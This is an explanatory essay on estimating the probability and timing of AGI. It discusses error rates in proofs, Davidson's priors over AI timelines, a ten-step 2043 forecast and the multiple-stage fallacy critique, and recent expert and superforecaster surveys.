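Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model fits the case, and the calculations are correct. In an impossibility proof about AGI, the linking premise belongs to the model. If the theory and the calculations each have a 99 per cent chance of being right, but the linking premise has a 30 per cent chance, P(A) is about 29 per cent, and the reader's estimate for AGI falls from 80 to about 56 per cent. Software that checks every logical step can make it almost certain that the calculations are correct, but it can't check whether the model describes real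 machines.

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for mistakes in an argument can move a moderate estimate in either direction, but tends to raise an estimate close to zero, because almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, possible mistakes should lower a figure close to 100 per cent, such as one from an argument that AGI is inevitable. A second, independent argument reduces the uncertainty. If two independent proofs each had a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be only 1 per cent. This calculation would not apply if the proofs shared a doubtful linking premise, because they would not be independent.

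### How often published arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often serious errors occur. Journals had retracted about 6 per 100,000 papers in a large medical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

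Mathematicians check proofs closely, but claimed proofs of famous conjectures still have a poor record. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger collected more than 100 claimed solutions to P versus NP, and experts accepted none of them. The journal that published the Ingenia theorem later published its refutation.

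A reader who knows only that someone has announced a proof that AGI is impossible should therefore be much less than 90 per cent confident that the proof is correct. If the reader gives it a 10 per cent chance of being correct, an 80 per cent estimate that AGI is feasible falls only to 72 per cent.

### Why not zero or one

Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which is a practical reason to avoid both. If someone gives AGI no chance, their odds are zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so they would have to dismiss even a working AGI as a trick. Someone who gave it one chance in a million could correct the mistake, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion would raise their probability to about 99.9 per cent.

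Extremely small probabilities cause nearly the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's remark that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. Nobody can be that sure of a calculation, though this doesn't mean that the accelerator was dangerous. A careful person can still be almost certain of a short proof that thousands of people have checked, such as the one for the halting problem.

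### Davidson's estimate from years of failure

Two published forecasts that predate the latest systems are based on such reasoning. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what we should expect if we knew little more than that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded by 2020. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

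He started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. The rule treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After 64 failed years, the chance is 1/66, or about 1.5 per cent, for 2021, and about 20 per cent for the whole period from 2021 to 2036.

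In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson says that this calculation has severe problems. For example, setting n to zero gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research. If each month counts as an attempt, that chance rises to 92 per cent.

Davidson therefore made the first-year chance, f, something the forecaster chooses. In the simplest version of his rule, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

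1 / (n + 1/f)

Laplace's rule is the case in which f is one half. The chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + m − 1 + 1/f). Davidson chose f using common sense and the record of comparable goals, such as other very ambitious technologies that scientific fields have tried to develop.

The simplest version of the rule assumes that AGI is possible, because the chance of success approaches 100 per cent as m grows. Davidson also considers an extension that gives some probability to AGI being impossible. The last column of the table shows the results for someone who thought in 1956 that there was a 20 per cent chance that AGI was impossible.

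| First-year chance, f | Chance of AGI in 2021 | Chance of AGI from 2021 to 2036 | Chance that AGI is impossible, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 9% | 29% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 4% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 21% |

Someone who expected quick success should take 64 years of failure as strong evidence that AGI is impossible, while someone who expected a long search should hardly change their mind. The years of failure are the same in every row, so almost all the difference between rows comes from the choice of f.

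Davidson also counted attempts in researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. Both had grown quickly, so recent years counted for more and the forecasts rose. His central estimate was about an 8 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent under other plausible assumptions. His shorter *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives a central estimate of 20 per cent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent.

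Critics can fairly say that AI research had no clear first attempt and that its chance of success has not been constant. In the basic model, every calendar year is a trial with the same chance of success, like repeated tosses of one biased coin, as the research group Epoch AI explains in a guide to the method. The calculation would also give similar figures for any other technology with a similar history, such as a machine that reads minds.

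The basic rule also ignores partial progress. If nobody has AGI by the end of 2026, and f is 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent, however much AI improved in the six years after 2020. This would be a serious fault in a final forecast, but it is acceptable in a prior, which is a starting estimate made before adding more detailed evidence. Anyone who quotes Davidson's 8 per cent today still has to add the evidence since 2020.

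### Ten steps to AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a more detailed estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. The contest judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems in large-scale use, with robot bodies where necessary, costing less than $25 an hour. They listed ten things that had to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

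| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
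| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The result is not an estimate of whether AGI is feasible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that AGI is possible and likely, and that even their demanding version is rather likely by 2100. Sanders was working on AGI at OpenAI when he wrote the paper. Their definition is also much stricter than the usual one because it requires robots, mass production and a low price, and a machine could match people at cognitive tasks without any of these.

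### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already objected to this style of forecasting. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he would have to pass six stages with at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance. According to *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, which sets out Yudkowsky's objection, a low figure may have been reasonable in advance, but Silver was wrong to imply that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only even chances at each of the other two.

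Yudkowsky identified three problems with such estimates:

- Forecasters may fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had succeeded, so their figures for the later stages are too low.
- They may overlook other routes to the same result, so that some of the stages are not really necessary.
- People tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages.

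A simple model shows how much the first problem can matter. Suppose that progress in AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success if progress is easy and a 10 per cent chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives 0.1 per cent. But the chance that all ten succeed is about 17 per cent, because they all tend to succeed if progress is easy.

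The final figure is also very sensitive to the individual estimates. Ten steps at 60 per cent each give 0.6 per cent, while ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the method gives answers that are systematically too low.

Multiplying probabilities is valid when several things are all necessary, because the chance that they all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) defends the method after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that doctors would ever revive people who have their bodies frozen. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities and could think of only one likely route to success. He had also wanted the answer to be high, so he was not looking for extra stages to lower it. He points out that businesses often estimate sales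 by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step of a purchase, and that this works fairly well. He accepts that it is hard to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and treats that as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection, and admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to give a low answer. They reply that their steps do not assume any particular design, and that they did condition each step on the success of earlier ones. For example, they assumed that chip factories would be built much faster in a world close to AGI. They also thought that regulation and war would be more likely in such a world, which lowers the result.

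Their most questionable figure is the 16 per cent for running costs. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough. If he is right, most or all of that gap disappears, and chip production becomes less of an obstacle. Changing the probabilities for running costs and chip production to 80 per cent each raises the final result from 0.4 to about 3.5 per cent.

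The formula for unsound arguments also applies here. If we use the judges' lowest figure, about 10 per cent, as the chance when the ten-step argument is flawed, we must be at least 94 per cent confident in the argument to keep the overall chance below 1 per cent. That is a lot of confidence to have in ten estimates, two of which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders introduce with "Hard to say".

### Which steps events have tested

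Most of the evidence since 2023 concerns the software steps. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from seconds in 2023. They still fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64 per cent of the time. These results make the first step look more likely than 60 per cent.

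The evidence on the second step is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed. But Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, still considers continuous learning an unsolved problem because models do not automatically update after each new experience.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as a warning that early progress can stall. They wrote that Waymo had been working on the problem for 14 years without reaching human-level performance, and that several rivals had given up. By 2025 Waymo was selling driverless rides in several American cities. This weakens the example, although driving in selected areas is easier than driving everywhere.

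Chip and power production is growing, but nobody knows how much will be needed. The International Energy Agency put the capacity of the world's largest data centres at 36 gigawatts in 2024, and experts surveyed in late 2025 expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. War, pandemics, depressions and regulation have not stopped AI research since 2023, but most of the 20 years remain.

Even if both software steps were now certain, multiplying the other eight probabilities would give only 1.7 per cent. Recent progress in software therefore does not refute the forecast, which depends mostly on the cost of computing and on robots.

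### Current forecasts

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by the standards of 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

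According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

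The year 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that it does gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the panel's overall chance reaches 50 per cent some time after 2050. The remaining 20 per cent covers the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also the possibilities that it arrives after 2100, say in 2110, that people decide not to build it, and that the panel can't agree that it exists.

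The panel has tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon afterwards. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, two more than earlier leading models had solved between them. Earlier work by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

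The spring survey gave another example. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected the highest estimate for any model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

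These errors are only a moderate reason to think that the 2050 estimate may be too late. A model can do well on programming tests long before it can outperform leading professionals in every office occupation, and many past forecasts of human-level AI were too early.

### How definitions and questions change the answers

A larger survey shows how much the answers depend on wording. AI Impacts, the group that found the error in Armstrong and Sotala's data, published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey, the year was 2061. But when the researchers were asked about the automation of all occupations, the year was 2098. Machines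 that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many answers were not carefully thought out.

About 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts sampled.

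Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares the Forecasting Research Institute's question with two other forecasts from 2026. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can score the prediction fairly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts a narrower milestone called an automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. A median of 2028 for automated coding and one of 2050 for every office occupation do not necessarily conflict, because they are for different milestones.

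People who lead AI companies mostly give earlier dates. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by autumn 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029. He has also said he used some of his urgent language to get governments and the public to take AGI seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could in principle improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

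Surveys about methods can also be mistaken for surveys about feasibility. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a 2025 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey of 475 researchers, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can hold that view and still be confident that AGI is feasible, because another approach might work.

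In October 2026, the publication Cybernews ran an online survey of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, but only 3.9 per cent, or four people, thought it could not be built. Another 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, while only 19.4 per cent said that current methods were enough, so at least a few people apparently believed that AGI existed but weren't sure current methods could produce it. Because the sample is so small, the survey is weak evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe.
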